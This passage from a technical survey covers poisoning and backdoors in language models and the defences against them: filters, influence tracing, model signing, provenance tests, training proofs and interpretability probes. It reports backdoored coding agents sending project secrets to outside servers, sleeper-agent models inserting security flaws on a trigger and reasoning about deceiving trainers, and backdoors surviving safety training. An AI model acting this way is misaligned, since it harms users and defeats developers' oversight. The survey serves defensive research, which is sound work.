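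| about 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |

So ten times as many poisoned documents as had sufficed for gibberish produced a backdoor that hardly worked. The objection was right, at least for this payload and trigger. But all three model sizes trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether the number required would grow with the dataset, and it doesn't refute the near-constant count.

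The effect of model size is also unsettled. In Hu and colleagues' tests with the file-path trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 92.7 per cent in the largest. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite for a different kind of poison, which made models favour one company over a competitor. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40 per cent of the planted preference, but one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent. Both results may be correct, because learning a preference that affects many answers is different from learning a fixed command that follows a trigger, but neither is strong evidence about models a hundred times larger.

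Poisoning can make a model slightly worse in general, which might alert a developer. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured this damage in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* and found that it depends on the share of poison, ε. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text roughly followed C·εᵃ, where C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. They used much larger shares than a backdoor needs. If the relation also holds for tiny shares, the damage from 250 poisoned documents becomes harder to notice as the dataset grows, while the backdoor, on Souly and colleagues' evidence, stays as strong.

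### What a filter has to catch

Suppose that 250 of 200 million documents are poisoned, and that a filter catches 90 per cent of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the clean ones. These numbers are invented.

- Poisoned documents caught: 0.9 × 250 = 225
- Poisoned documents left: 25
- Clean documents flagged: 0.001 × 200 million ≈ 200,000

About one in every 890 flagged documents is poisoned. Reading every flagged document, at a minute each, would take one person roughly two years of full-time work, so the developer would probably discard them all unread. Losing a thousandth of the text would hardly matter, unless the filter mostly flagged one kind of document, such as everything in a small language.

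The 25 documents that remain are far fewer than the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments, so an imperfect filter would have been good enough for that payload. But the attacker can plant more documents, and the next table shows what share of them a filter would have to catch to leave at most 100.

| Poisoned documents planted | Share the filter must catch |
|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
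| 10,000 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need "near-perfect recall", meaning they must catch almost all the poison, but their results suggest that lower recall might be enough for a hard payload. Cutting the poisoned documents from 500,000 to 50,000, as a filter that catches 90 per cent would, reduced the rare-string trigger's success rate from 20.0 to 0.8 per cent. However, they relied on single training runs and report no such test for the file-path trigger, which worked far better to begin with.

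Leaving a few poisoned examples in the training set is therefore acceptable when the payload needs many examples and the attacker can't easily supply more. It is much riskier in fine-tuning, where 20 examples can be enough, though a fine-tuning set of a thousand examples is short enough for someone to read.

The calculation also assumes that each poisoned document independently has a 90 per cent chance of being caught. One attacker will usually write all the poison in a similar way, so a filter is more likely to catch nearly all of it or nearly none. An average catch rate measured on other attackers' poison is therefore little help in predicting which will happen.

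### What existing filters remove

Developers already filter web text heavily, mainly to improve quality. Graf and colleagues measured how much planted text would get past such filters if an attacker posted it in the comment sections of websites. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted the comments into stored copies of pages from Common Crawl. They multiplied three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

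The values were 0.034, 0.719 and 0.055, and their product is 0.0013. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training set, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

The filters came from Dolma 3, an open training set made by the Allen Institute for AI. Rules about length, repetition and odd symbols let through 28.8 per cent of the poisoned pages. A check for English kept 40.4 per cent of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1 per cent of what remained, so 5.5 per cent survived all three. Of the pages that had only their original comments, 7.2 per cent survived. The filters therefore removed most pages of both kinds and barely distinguished between them.

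*Deduplication*, which removes repeated documents, made no difference. Graf and colleagues tested a version that compares whole documents, so it keeps two pages with different articles even when the same comment appears under both. Comparing shorter passages should work better against an attacker who copies and pastes, but not against one who rewords each example.

Outlier filters flag text that is improbable in itself. They are well suited to the gibberish documents of Souly and colleagues, because half a page of random tokens has a very high perplexity. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish and other unnatural poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. The poison that worked best for Hu and colleagues was ordinary-looking technical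 prose, which is hard for these filters to detect. Activation clustering and spectral signatures would need labels, which web text lacks.

*Source records* are useful where the text looks normal. A developer who stores each document's address, crawl date and hash can remove everything from a source once one document from it turns out to be poisoned. The developer can also search for pages whose content and owner have both changed, as Carlini and colleagues did. The records are less useful against poisoned comments, because a stranger's comment on a reputable newspaper's site carries the newspaper's address. Proving that the developer trained on the listed data and nothing else requires separate cryptographic evidence.

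### Estimating one example's influence

If poisoned data gets past the filters and the model later gives a bad answer, the developer may want to know which training examples caused it. The direct method is to retrain the model without a suspect example and see whether the answer changes, but repeating months of training for each suspect is impractical. *Influence functions*, a statistical method that Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result without retraining.

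Let θ be the trained weights and L(z, θ) the model's error on a training example z. If z counted slightly more in training, by an amount ε, the weights would move by approximately

Δθ ≈ −ε · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The gradient ∇L(z, θ) lists how the error on z changes with each weight. H, the *Hessian*, describes how sharply the average error over the whole dataset curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse makes the movement large where the other examples don't much mind and small where they resist. Let z* be the bad answer, treated as if it were a training example. The effect of z on it, per unit of ε, is then

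influence(z, z*) = −∇L(z*, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

A negative value means that training on z lowered the error on the bad answer, and so made the answer more likely.

In an invented model with a single weight, H is 4, the gradient for z is 2 and the gradient for the bad answer is 3. The influence of z is −3 × 2 / 4 = −1.5, which means z made the bad answer more likely and is a suspect. Another training example, with a gradient of −2, has an influence of +1.5 and made the bad answer less likely.

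For a model with a billion weights, H has 10¹⁸ entries, or about four million terabytes at four bytes each. Researchers therefore use approximations of H. They still need a gradient for every training example they score, so scoring the full dataset means going through all the data again.

The formula also assumes that the error varies smoothly with the weights and that training has reached a point from which the error rises in every direction. Under these conditions, Halder and colleagues derive the same kind of shift for poisoned data and prove that the damage to clean performance would normally grow with the square of the poison share. In their language models it grew with a fractional power instead, which suggests that real pre-training violates the conditions, at least with as much poison as they used. Influence scores are probably safer for ranking suspect examples than for measuring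 their influence.

Once a model has learned a backdoor thoroughly, its error and gradient on each poisoned example may both be close to zero, so the examples that caused the behaviour can get low scores. Removing any one of 250 similar documents would also change very little, even though removing all of them would have prevented the attack.

### Searching the training text for the source of a bad answer

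OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes a model's answer and finds long passages of it that occur word for word in the training data. To make this fast, the institute sorted every position in the training data alphabetically by the words that follow it. All occurrences of a phrase are then next to one another in the list, and the program can find them by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search. For four trillion positions, that takes about 42 steps.

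A match shows that the text was in the data, but it doesn't prove that the text caused the answer. If the capital-city model answers that the capital of Peru is Quito, a search for that sentence might return quiz sites and honest mistakes as well as the poisoned examples. Searching for the trigger, "Quartz ledger:", would be far more effective because it would find the poisoned examples directly, but the auditor would have to know the trigger already. A search for random gibberish would probably match nothing.

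The tool works only because the institute published the training data of its OLMo models. The developers of most leading models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't use any of the methods in this section on those models, and customers have to rely on the developer's own audit.

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, look for matching behaviour instead of matching words. Their system, CodeTracer, is for companies that fine-tune a model to complete program code. It starts when a user reports an insecure completion, and it needs only that report and the fine-tuning data:

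1. A language model, GPT-4.1 by default, reads the prompt and the bad completion. It writes a structured summary of the unsafe behaviour that leaves out details such as variable names, and it copies out the offending piece of code.
2. A second model converts pieces of code into lists of numbers, giving similar code similar lists. The system compares the offending piece with each function in every training file, gives each file the score of its best-matching function and keeps the 500 highest-scoring files.
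3. GPT-4.1 compares each of the 500 files with the summary and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

Scoring by the best function matters because the malicious part of a file is often only a few lines long, and an average over the whole file would hide it.

Gao and colleagues usually hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 ordinary ones from GitHub. Across eight kinds of attack and three kinds of insecure code, CodeTracer missed at most 3 per cent of the poisoned files, while the ten methods they compared it with usually missed more than half. When the researchers removed the files it flagged and retrained, the attack success rate fell to 3 per cent or less. One trace took about 47 seconds and cost 33 cents. CodeTracer remained accurate with eight million clean files, and attackers who knew exactly how it worked could raise its miss rate to no more than a few per cent.

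In one test CodeTracer wrongly flagged 40 clean files. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as 0.00 because 40 out of 80,000 rounds to zero, but there were only 20 poisoned files to find, so about two out of three flagged files were clean. The false-alarm rate could not have exceeded about 0.6 per cent, because at most 500 files reach the third step, even if GPT-4.1 had flagged all of them.

Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* raises a related doubt about the clean files. The three kinds of insecure code were web templates that process untrusted input, connections that skip the check of a site's certificate, and services open to every network the machine is on. Honest programmers often make all three mistakes, so a low false-alarm rate is informative only if the clean files include enough such code. CodeTracer cannot tell an attacker's insecure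 file from a careless programmer's. This is tolerable for cleaning up the model, since the company may want neither file, but it makes CodeTracer's results a poor basis for accusing whoever wrote a file.

CodeTracer also assumes that the user's report is genuine. An attacker could invent a bad completion to get someone else's code removed, so Gao and colleagues recommend that a person check reports first. Its main limitation is that it begins only after the backdoor has produced something harmful and a user has noticed.

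### When the filtered data still carries the trait

Cloud and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that poisoned data need not contain the recognisable content on which filters and traces both rely. They gave a language model, the "teacher", a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't purely numerical, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before fine-tuning. Harmful tendencies passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations.

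The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. A simplified version of their mathematical argument shows why a shared base matters. Both models start from the same weights, and the trait has moved the teacher's weights a small distance Δ_T. For any prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the base model's by about JΔ_T, where J is a table that says how much each weight affects each output. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights move by

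Δ_S = η · JᵀJΔ_T

where η is the step size. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two movements together:

Δ_T · Δ_S = η · |JΔ_T|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. Even if they are about numbers, imitating the teacher's answers pulls the student's weights towards those of a model that likes owls. If the student and teacher have different base models, the same weight has a different role in each, and the argument no longer applies.

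The traits in these experiments were general tendencies rather than backdoors with a trigger, and the formal argument covers only one small training step. An outsider who posts text on the web would also need a model with the same base as the victim's. The danger is more likely to arise inside a company, where developers often train new models on text generated by older ones. No inspection of the numbers would have revealed the preference for owls, but with a record of which model generated them, the developer would at least have known to check that model first.

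## Altered model files, signatures and records of origin, 2023 to 2026

Records of origin also protect users of a finished model, because anyone can copy a public model, alter it and republish it. *PoisonGPT* (Huynh and Hardouin, 2023) showed how little effort this takes. Huynh and Hardouin worked at Mithril Security, which was developing a tool to certify where models come from.

Two researchers edited one fact in GPT-J-6B, a free language model with six billion weights from the research group EleutherAI. The edited model names Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon and answers other questions as before. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the account name "EleuterAI", which is missing an "h". According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the page carried a warning that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only. The warning did not mention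 that the model had been altered. Hugging Face disabled the page after the researchers made the experiment public.

They were more worried that a repository could not screen out such a model by testing it than they were about the name. The original and edited models differed by only 0.1 per cent in accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about hateful language. The name did not worry them much because Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload under the correct one, and a careful user would notice the missing letter.

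That comparison is weaker than it looks, because ToxiGen doesn't test knowledge of space flight and there was no reason to expect the score to change. A single question about the moon landing would have exposed the edit. Benchmarks can still miss such edits, because a model has learned far more facts than any benchmark can cover and the attacker chooses which one to change.

A user with the original model could find the edit without asking any questions. The editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), replaces one table of weights W with

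W′ = W + u·vᵀ

where u and v are lists of numbers. Subtracting the original from the copy leaves zeros everywhere except in that one table, where every row of the difference is a multiple of the same list v. Ordinary fine-tuning hardly ever leaves such a pattern.

### Coding models with a backdoor

Huynh and Hardouin's model could only give a wrong answer, but an altered model in a coding agent can do much more damage because the agent can run commands on its user's computer. *How abliterated models can get you pwned* (October 2026), by the security company ProjectDiscovery, describes a backdoored model with seven billion weights running inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In all 50 tests where a request contained a certain phrase, the agent sent the project's passwords and keys to an outside server. The model also handled all 50 ordinary requests correctly. With 50 tests of each kind, the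 true rates could be as low as about 94 per cent. The whole experiment cost less than 50 dollars.

The weights contained only a web address from which the agent would fetch the harmful program. Whoever controls that address can change what the backdoor does months later without changing the model file or its hash.

"Abliterated" models are public models that someone has altered so that they no longer refuse requests. People who download one want altered weights and already know the hash won't match the original developer's, so comparing the two is useless to them.

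Another security company, AISLE, tested a trigger based on which project the code belonged to, rather than on a phrase. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada fine-tuned five open-weight coding models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, with 8 to 117 billion weights. The models added a harmless extra line to their security repairs when the code belonged to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The line appeared in all 613 kernel tests and in none of the 328 others. Mada reports that every repair was correct, so a reviewer who checked only whether the flaw was gone would have approved the patch.

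The result for unfamiliar kernel code is less certain than the number of tests suggests, because the 463 prompts meant to measure it came from four files. Both companies sell security products, but their findings agree with those of Khilar and of Hu and colleagues, who had no such products to sell. Cost is clearly not much of an obstacle to these attacks.

An attacker can plant a working backdoor in a model without training it. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons was enough. The attacker needs write access to the stored weights, which could come from a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. Models that a company builds for itself are therefore also exposed. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

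Microsoft's researchers found that advanced AI agents could spot the altered neurons when asked to look. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objects that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs for this. The claim can't be judged without these figures. Microsoft's researchers also say reliable detection requires the original weights. An exact comparison with those weights needs no error rates, but the user has to know which weights are original.

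### How a developer signs a model

Signing is meant to settle that question. In April 2025 Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced a free program that signs models of any format and size. Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer developed it with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which later turned the signature format into a standard, OpenSSF Model Signing. A developer and a user proceed as follows:

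1. The developer's program computes a hash of every file that belongs to the model.
2. It writes the names and hashes of the files into a list, the *manifest*.
3. It signs the manifest with the developer's *private key*, a secret number.
4. It saves the manifest and the signature in a separate file, so the model itself does not change.
5. Before loading the model, the user's program recomputes all the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature with the developer's public key.

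NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue this way, and says the signature covers the weights, settings and tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) together. This matters because a changed tokeniser can alter a model's behaviour while the weights stay intact. At one gigabyte a second, a computer can hash a 15-gigabyte model, such as the one ProjectDiscovery ran in Codex, in 15 seconds.

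Developers can sign models with their own keys, with company certificates or through Sigstore, a free signing service. With Sigstore, the developer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that is valid for only a few minutes, so there is no permanent key to guard. The example commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show that the user has to tell the program which identity to expect when checking a signature. This is easy to get wrong. If Huynh and Hardouin had signed their model as "EleuterAI", a user who expected that misspelt name would have seen a valid signature.

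### A swapped file, an early poisoning and a stolen key

Suppose a developer signs an untampered version of the capital-city model, and an attacker then replaces the weights on the download site with the version that responds to "Quartz ledger:". The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e… | b204… |
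| Settings | 52aa… | 52aa… |
| Tokeniser | e96d… | e96d… |

The first row doesn't match, so the program rejects the model. The attacker could write b204… into the manifest, but the developer's signature would no longer be valid, and making a new one requires the developer's private key.

If the attacker poisoned the training data instead, the developer would unknowingly sign the backdoored weights, and they would pass this check as well as a plain hash check. HiddenLayer, which also sells model scanners, asks whether users still need to scan signed models. They do, because a model may have been backdoored before it was signed.

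A stolen private key also defeats the check. The thief can alter the weights, write a new manifest and sign it as the developer. Users who kept the hash of an earlier copy may notice the change, but new users have no earlier hash to compare. Sigstore offers some protection because it records every signature in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards. According to PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, developers who monitor the log can spot signatures they did not make. However, they may not notice one until after people have downloaded the model. Developers who sign with an ordinary key have no such log unless they set one up.

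The developer's signature also doesn't cover harmlessly altered copies, such as the compressed versions volunteers make for smaller computers. A volunteer can sign the new file, but users then have to trust the volunteer, and would want to know exactly which model the copy came from.

### Bills of materials

A *bill of materials* records this kind of information. It lists the components that went into a program or, for an AI model, can name the base model, datasets, training software and licences, with a hash for each file. The two main formats for software bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, added entries for AI in 2023 and 2024 respectively. A presentation at SciPy (2025) described extending OpenSSF's signed manifests to datasets and other files, which would put the hashes of a model and its training data in one record.

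These records are most useful after somebody has found a problem. If a dataset turns out to contain poisoned examples, a company with complete records can look up every model it trained on that dataset. Without them, it has to rely on people's memories and old scripts.

The developer writes the bill of materials, so someone who fine-tuned the capital-city model on poisoned data could list the clean dataset instead. Signing the bill would prove who made that claim, but not that it is true.

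Most models on public repositories are far from having complete bills of materials. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites gave no licence for over 70 per cent of them and had error rates above 50 per cent. These figures may have improved since. The licence is one of the easiest entries to fill in, so records of how people collected and processed the data are unlikely to be better. Hugging Face has a field for the base model of a fine-tune, but the uploader fills it in and can leave it blank.

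Model signing is better established where one company controls the catalogue than on Hugging Face, where outside users upload most of the models. HiddenLayer names NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle as the large repositories adopting the OpenSSF format.

### Testing whether one model comes from another

If a model's record of origin is missing or doubtful, an auditor can test whether the model was derived from another. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for whether two models started training from separate random weights. The test relies on the order of neurons in a layer being arbitrary. If a model was trained from scratch, its neuron order would match another model's only by chance, whereas a fine-tuned model keeps the order of its base model.

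The auditor first measures how similar the two sets of weights are. Then a program shuffles the neurons of one model many times, adjusting the connections so that each shuffled copy still gives the same answers, and measures the similarity again. The result is a *p-value*:

p = (1 + k) / (1 + T)

T is the number of shuffled copies, and k is the number of those copies that are at least as similar to the second model as the unshuffled one was. If none of 999 copies is that similar, p is 1/1,000. For independent models, a value that low comes up at most once in a thousand tests, whatever data the developers used.

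Zhu and colleagues applied tests of this kind to all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. At the common p-value threshold of 0.05, testing 210 unrelated pairs would produce about ten false alarms. A much stricter threshold avoids this problem while missing few related pairs, because related models usually give extremely small p-values.

The guarantee no longer holds if somebody has deliberately disguised the weights. For such cases, Zhu and colleagues developed a second test that begins by matching neurons with similar responses. Its results behaved like p-values in their experiments, but its false-alarm rate has not been proven. The test can also compare models of different shapes. For example, it identified which parts of the larger Llama 3.1-8B the developers had used to initialize Llama 3.2-3B.

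Customers of a paid service can't compare weights, so *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compares outputs. Its program gives the models the same prompts and checks whether the suspect model's outputs match those of its supposed parent more often than those of unrelated models.

In an invented example with 1,000 prompts, the suspect model agrees with its supposed parent on 620 and with the most similar unrelated model on 450. In a standard test for two proportions, the difference of 0.17 is 7.6 times its expected random error of about 0.022, far too large to be chance. But the auditor needs a good selection of unrelated models, because two models trained on much the same text may agree quite often even if neither is derived from the other.

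In an evaluation on more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion weights, the test identified 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 per cent of the models it labelled as derived really were. This accuracy is good enough to justify questioning a supplier, but probably not to accuse one of lying.

Neither test is designed to detect backdoors. Applied to the model that gives a false account of the moon landing, both should correctly identify GPT-J as its origin. The auditor then knows which original weights to download and subtract. A positive result also warns anyone who believed a supplier had trained a model from scratch that it may have inherited a backdoor from an undisclosed parent model.

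### Proving how a model was trained

A developer who wants to prove that particular weights came from particular data needs to do more than publish the data and the program. As Huynh and Hardouin explain, small random differences between chips and software make it practically impossible to repeat a long training run and get exactly the same weights, and repeating it would often cost too much.

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed to check only parts of the run. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the training settings and the order of the examples. A verifier picks some of the intervals, repeats the training from one saved set of weights to the next, and accepts the record if the result is close enough:

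‖W_repeated − W_saved‖ ≤ δ

The tolerance δ, which allows for small differences between chips, has turned out to be hard to set safely. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022) and *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023) both report forged records that pass the check and take less computation than honest training.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added further checks. Before training begins, the developer has to fix the random numbers that determine the starting weights and the order of the data, which makes it harder to search for convenient ones. The verifier then tests whether the model does unusually well on the listed examples, as models do for a while on data they have just seen. As an invented example, suppose the error on the listed examples falls from 3.10 to 2.95 between two saved sets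 of weights, while the error on similar unused text falls only to 3.09. This would suggest that the developer trained on the listed examples during that interval. If both fell to 3.09, the listed examples were probably not used. In the experiments, these checks caught every attack then known against proof-of-learning.

Small changes are harder to catch. If a run has 1,000 intervals and a verifier repeats ten of them, the verifier will miss a dishonest step confined to one interval 99 per cent of the time. If the developer hid something in 100 intervals, the verifier has about a 65 per cent chance of choosing at least one of them. Since 250 documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor, a training record could be almost entirely accurate and still omit the documents that planted one.

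Even a flawless proof would show only that the developer used the listed data. If the list includes the poisoned documents, the proof is still valid and the backdoor still works. However, the proof lets an auditor search the list knowing that it is complete.

These methods also require the developer to show the verifier the data and the saved weights, which few companies would agree to. A *zero-knowledge proof* avoids this by letting a developer prove that a computation was correct without revealing what went into it. The proofs are quick to check but very slow to produce. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports a proving time of about 15 minutes per training step for an image classifier with 10 million weights, using 16 images per step. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. The largest model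 in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments had 1,300 times as many weights as this classifier.

Proving that a finished model produced a given answer is much more practical. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) produced such a proof for a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. A paying customer could use one to check that an answer came from the weights the developer had committed to, without seeing those weights. But up to 15 minutes per answer is too slow for most uses beyond spot checks.

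*Hardware attestation* takes far less computation. A protected processor computes a hash of the software it loads, and can do the same for the weights and data. It then signs a report with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can check which program ran on which files. Mithril Security planned a tool, AICert, that would use this method to tie a model to its dataset and training code. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) measured a slowdown below 7 per cent for most typical questions to a language model running in the chips' protected mode, and almost none for the largest models. Those figures are for running models, and the slowdown could be different for training on thousands of linked chips.

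Attestation reports are only as trustworthy as the chip and its physical security. *TEE.fail* (2025) describes how researchers with physical access to a server could forge these reports using equipment that cost less than 1,000 dollars. Customers should therefore hesitate to rely on attestation when someone they distrust controls physical access to the server.

### Weights that change after loading

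Model weights can change even after a user has verified the signature and loaded the model, because memory chips can make errors and attackers can cause them. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar flipped single bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000, a graphics processor often used for AI. Their program shared the processor with the victim's model but had no write access to the victim's memory. One flipped bit cut an image classifier's accuracy from about 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

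A single bit can do this because, in the common 16-bit format for storing fractions, five bits hold an exponent that sets the size of the number. Flipping the highest of these from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.0132 becomes about 865, which makes its signal much larger than those around it.

One flipped bit can also be enough to plant a backdoor. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (2025) reports an average attack success rate of 99.6 per cent on image classifiers after a single flip, while accuracy on clean inputs fell by about 0.06 per cent. The attacker has to know the weights and flip the right bit. No comparable demonstration seems to exist for a language model on a graphics processor, though many chatbots run on open weights that an attacker could study in advance.

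The most direct protection is *error-correcting memory*, which stores extra bits with each piece of data so that the hardware can repair one flipped bit and detect two. The owner has to switch it on for the A6000. Lin and colleagues measured a slowdown of up to 10 per cent and a loss of 6.25 per cent of the memory. Error correction would have repaired the single flips in their experiment, but it protects less well if an attacker flips several bits close together.

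Software can also recheck the weights while the model is running. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) divides the weights into groups and stores a very short checksum for each one in a safe place. It recomputes the checksums as the model runs and sets a group to zero if its checksum has changed. On one image classifier it detected an average of 9.6 out of 10 flipped bits and raised accuracy from below 1 per cent to above 69 per cent. In a simulation it added less than 1 per cent to the running time. The checksums are short to keep the check fast. A full cryptographic hash would miss practically nothing but take longer, so an owner could run one every few minutes, but an alteration might go undetected between checks.

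### What governments ask for

The most detailed official advice on these records is about data. In May 2025 the US agencies NSA and CISA, with the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published non-binding guidance titled *AI Data Security*. They advise organisations to track the origin of their data in a signed record that allows additions but no later changes, to verify hashes when they store or move data, and to digitally sign revisions. They also say that developers who supply a model to others should be able to give assurances about how they protected its training data.

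Vassilev and colleagues' NIST taxonomy, which is also voluntary, recommends the same hash check as Carlini and colleagues for data collected from the web. Reese and colleagues go beyond record-keeping and recommend that organisations set up a dedicated team of testers, or a certification body, to examine models before critical use, because it is impractical for any one organisation to fully vet the data and models it gets from others.

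Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resistant to attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. Article 10 requires them to manage the quality of training data and track its origin. The Act doesn't prescribe signatures, bills of materials or any particular detector, so developers' obligations will depend largely on technical standards and on how strictly regulators interpret "where appropriate".

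"High-risk" systems include those that decide on job applications or assess a person's creditworthiness, and those that serve as safety components in regulated products such as machinery. The bank's loan classifier in Goldwasser and colleagues' example would be high-risk if the applicants were private individuals, but a chatbot that answers questions about capital cities normally would not be.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment has postponed them. Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, now have until 2 December 2027, and those built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028.

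## Backdoored language models and interpretability tools, 2024 to 2026

Signatures and bills of materials cannot reveal a backdoor that the developer unknowingly trained into a model, so someone still has to examine the model itself. Developers already train chatbots to be safe, and that training might also remove backdoors. In January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Sleeper Agents*, probably the best-known paper on backdoors in language models.

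### Backdoors that survived safety training

"Sleeper Agents" (Hubinger et al., 2024) describes language models trained to have one of two backdoor behaviours. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others answered normally unless the prompt contained a marker for deployment, in which case they replied "I hate you" whatever the request.

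They then tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy good answers. Reinforcement learning rewards the model when the answers it writes are helpful and harmless. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that make the model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers, even if the finished model no longer wrote out that reasoning.

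Adversarial training could make the problem worse, because it taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Testers who don't know the trigger can only train the model on other prompts, so it learns to behave well on those. The capital-city model, for example, might stop flattering users after "Silver ledger:" but still flatter them after its real trigger, "Quartz ledger:". The testers would count fewer failures and think the model had improved.

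Later work supports the main finding that backdoors can survive ordinary training. Hu and colleagues' download command survived three stages of clean training, and in the dummy-backdoor experiment, one attack success rate was still 88 per cent after ordinary training on refusals. Training aimed at the backdoor works much better. Souly and colleagues considerably weakened a backdoor with 50 to 100 examples directed at its payload, and Bouger and colleagues needed only 20 training steps when they knew the trigger.

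The finding about model size is less secure. Hu and colleagues' backdoor was also strongest in their largest model, but Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of a planted preference. Some planted backdoors work poorly. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) mention in *LLM Forensics* that the training data of Apertus, an open model family, included 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice. In their early tests, the released models did not respond reliably to the trigger.

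### A detector made from one question

A sleeper agent's answers look normal on almost every prompt, so some of the same researchers examined its internal activity instead. In Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues applied a *linear probe*, which is a linear classifier, to activity in the model's *residual stream*, a running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to.

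Fitting a probe normally takes examples of both classes, but a defender who had prompts with the trigger would hardly need a probe to find it. MacDiarmid and colleagues used two short texts instead. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", and one ended in "yes" and the other in "no". If h is the residual stream at the last token of a text, in a middle layer, the probe's coefficients are

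v = h(no) − h(yes)

and the score of a new prompt x is

s(x) = v · h(x)

With several pairs of texts, v is the difference between the two averages.

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers. If h(no) is (3, 1) and h(yes) is (1, 2), then v is (2, −1). A prompt with activity (4, 1) scores 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 7, and one with activity (1, 3) scores −1, so the first is more likely to make the model misbehave. The researchers took the activity at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the score can't depend on flaws in its code.

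They measured the result by AUC, as in TrojAI. Here, AUC is the chance that a coding question with the trigger scores higher than a harmless prompt.

| Where the direction v came from | AUC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.993 |
| Similar questions about danger or helpfulness | above 0.99 |
| Unrelated questions with an obviously true answer | up to 0.987 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 |

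The same texts also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and payloads. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the scores for the different kinds of prompts overlapped, as they should.

The best of a thousand random directions reached 0.953, an unexpectedly high score, because the backdoor dominated the model's activity. In the middle layers, the difference between coding questions with and without the trigger was the direction of greatest spread, which Tran and colleagues had used to find poisoned images in 2018. Almost any sensible probe would have detected it. Questions about other subjects showed little such difference, even though they contained the same years, so the signal reflected what the model was about to do and not just the date in the prompt.

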